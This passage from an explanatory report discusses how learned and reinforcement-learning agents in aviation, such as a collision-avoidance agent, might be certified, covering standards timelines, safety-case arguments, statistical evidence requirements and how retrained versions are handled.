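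The industry standard is also late. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and its American counterpart, SAE International, formed a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) announced the consultation on the draft, which opened in August 2025. That same month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target. By late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* listed the end of the year instead. The group plans a separate report on reinforcement learning that will identify where the standard does not fit. Requirements specific to reinforcement learning will probably come later still.

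An authority can write a special condition, an extra set of requirements for a design that the existing rules don't adequately cover. The UK Civil Aviation Authority takes this route in *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* because it considers the specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate for machine learning. The first European approvals are likely to be for modest functions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected them to be for systems that warn of runway overruns, followed by traffic detection. A system that only warns the crew is much easier to approve than an agent that controls the aircraft.

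*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes two ideas that could help developers of learned agents. The first is to lower the assurance level by one for a system that makes operations safer overall, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The second is "shadow operations", in which the system runs on real data without controlling anything.

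Shadow operations would provide realistic encounters, but slowly. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would meet about 3,000 threatening encounters a year at the rate assumed for the collision-avoidance agent. If the agent handled all of them correctly, one year would be evidence that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters, but the allowed rate is a hundred times lower. Because nobody follows the agent's advice in shadow operations, engineers would also need a simulator to work out what would have happened if someone had.

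### The United States and road vehicles

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The FAA intends to proceed step by step, gaining experience in lower-risk uses first. It could also recognise the industry standard ARP6983 as a way to show compliance, as it did with DO-178C for conventional software.

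For automated road vehicles, the American standard UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each claim. The standard sets no pass mark for road performance. An assessor checks whether the argument is complete and supported by the evidence.

The international standard ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without anything breaking, such as a camera failing to recognise an unusual vehicle. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer must make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough, search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable, and justify the criteria for acceptable risk.

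The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next encounter will be of a type not seen before. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If 300,000 recorded encounters include 30 types that occurred only once, the chance is about one in 10,000. This is ten times the failure rate allowed for the collision-avoidance agent, so the agent would have to handle at least nine in ten encounters of new types safely. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides encounters into types.

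None of these approaches sets a minimum level of coverage for learned behaviour. EASA's objectives for data and testing give no threshold, and the questions it suggests to other regulators are only about whether the evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". DO-178C can require complete MC/DC coverage of conventional software because the source code determines which conditions must be covered. The developer of a learned agent chooses the cells used to measure coverage, so they could more easily meet a rule requiring 90% of cells to be filled by making the cells larger.

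### How an argument combines evidence

A safety case can divide one claim among several kinds of evidence. Suppose the developer has to show that at most 10 in a million encounters end in a near-collision, and that the aircraft has the climbing fallback as a run-time safeguard. The argument could allocate the risk like this:

| Encounters | Near-collisions allowed per million encounters | Evidence |
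|---|---|---|
| The fallback has enough time, and the proof's assumptions hold | 0 | Proof that the safeguard works in every such state |
| The encounter begins too late for the fallback (at most 1,000 per million), and the agent fails in at most 0.5% of these | 5 | Traffic records and failure-free runs |
| An assumption of the proof fails, for instance because the aircraft climbs too slowly | 2 | Flight tests and component failure rates |
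| Conditions are outside the ODD | 2 | Traffic and weather records |

The total is 9 per million, which meets the limit. For the last two rows, the developer makes the worst-case assumption that every such encounter ends in a near-collision.

Four figures in this argument need statistical support: the frequency of late encounters, the agent's failure rate in them, and the frequencies in the last two rows. For 95% confidence in all four at once, the union bound requires 98.75% confidence in each. The agent then needs 875 failure-free runs, drawn at random from encounters that begin too late for the fallback. A simulator could complete these runs in about a second.

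The claim about the ODD is far harder to support. Showing directly that fewer than two encounters in a million fall outside it takes about 2.2 million recorded encounters, all inside it. At one encounter per 10,000 flight hours, collecting them would take 22 billion flight hours, or more than 700 years for the fleet of 10,000 aircraft. The developer would have to widen the ODD, show that the safeguard also works beyond it, or find evidence about the weather and traffic without waiting for encounters. More training or testing of the agent inside the ODD would not help support this claim.

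*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a method for building safety arguments about machine learning, to reinforcement learning. The argument needs safety requirements separate from the reward, and evidence that the trained agent meets them, because a high reward does not establish safety.

A safety case also depends on the tools that produced its evidence. In its paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA suggests that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. For example, a developer might train a second agent to search for failures in the first. Engineers can verify any failure it finds by replaying the encounter, but if it finds none, they have nothing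 to replay. If the safety case relied on that result, the search tool would need qualification.

### What change reopens the certificate

Aviation rules divide design changes into minor ones, which have no appreciable effect on airworthiness, and major ones, which generally need the authority's approval. For a learned agent, it is hard to tell which kind an update is, because the number of network parameters that retraining changes does not show how much the agent's decisions have changed. Changing even a few parameters may reverse an important decision.

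Comparing the two versions' decisions is more informative than comparing their numbers. In the same encounter, two frozen policies behave identically until they reach a state where they choose different actions, so an old test run also counts for the new version if both would choose the same action at every step. Suppose the old agent passed 300,000 simulated encounters with eight decisions each. The developer gives the new agent all 2.4 million recorded states and finds that it would have acted differently in 120 of the encounters. The developer only needs to rerun those 120, with the same starting conditions and the same random disturbances. If the new agent passes them all, it also has a record of 300,000 encounters without a failure.

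This shortcut requires a simulator that can reproduce each run exactly and a retraining process that did not use the test encounters. Reusing the same encounters for many versions also makes it more likely that a bad version will pass. To support the limit of one in 100,000 for ten versions, with 95% confidence in all of them together, the developer needs about 530,000 encounters instead of 300,000. For real flights, the developer can compare the versions' decisions but cannot rerun the encounters where those decisions differ.

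A frozen policy can still respond differently each time it meets the same state. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes an agent that learns in a simulation and then handles live traffic data with a fixed policy. During training, its network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a deployed agent also chose its actions this way, a safe response in one test would not show that it would respond safely the next time it met the same state. A certifier should therefore ask how the frozen policy turns probabilities into actions.

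Under the EU AI Act's general rules, changes to an agent that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. This rule does not apply directly to aircraft, because aviation has its own approval procedures. An aviation authority could, however, take a similar approach by approving a fixed update procedure that limits what may change and sets tests that every new version must pass before it takes control. The agent would then be a series of frozen versions, and the software that accepts or rejects each one would itself be safety-critical.

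Even such a procedure would not cover every change. EASA wants operators to detect worsening performance, shifts in the data and unexpected behaviour after approval. If developers update an agent because traffic patterns have changed, they need new test encounters in the proportions found in current traffic, even if the new version makes the same decision as the old one in every recorded state.
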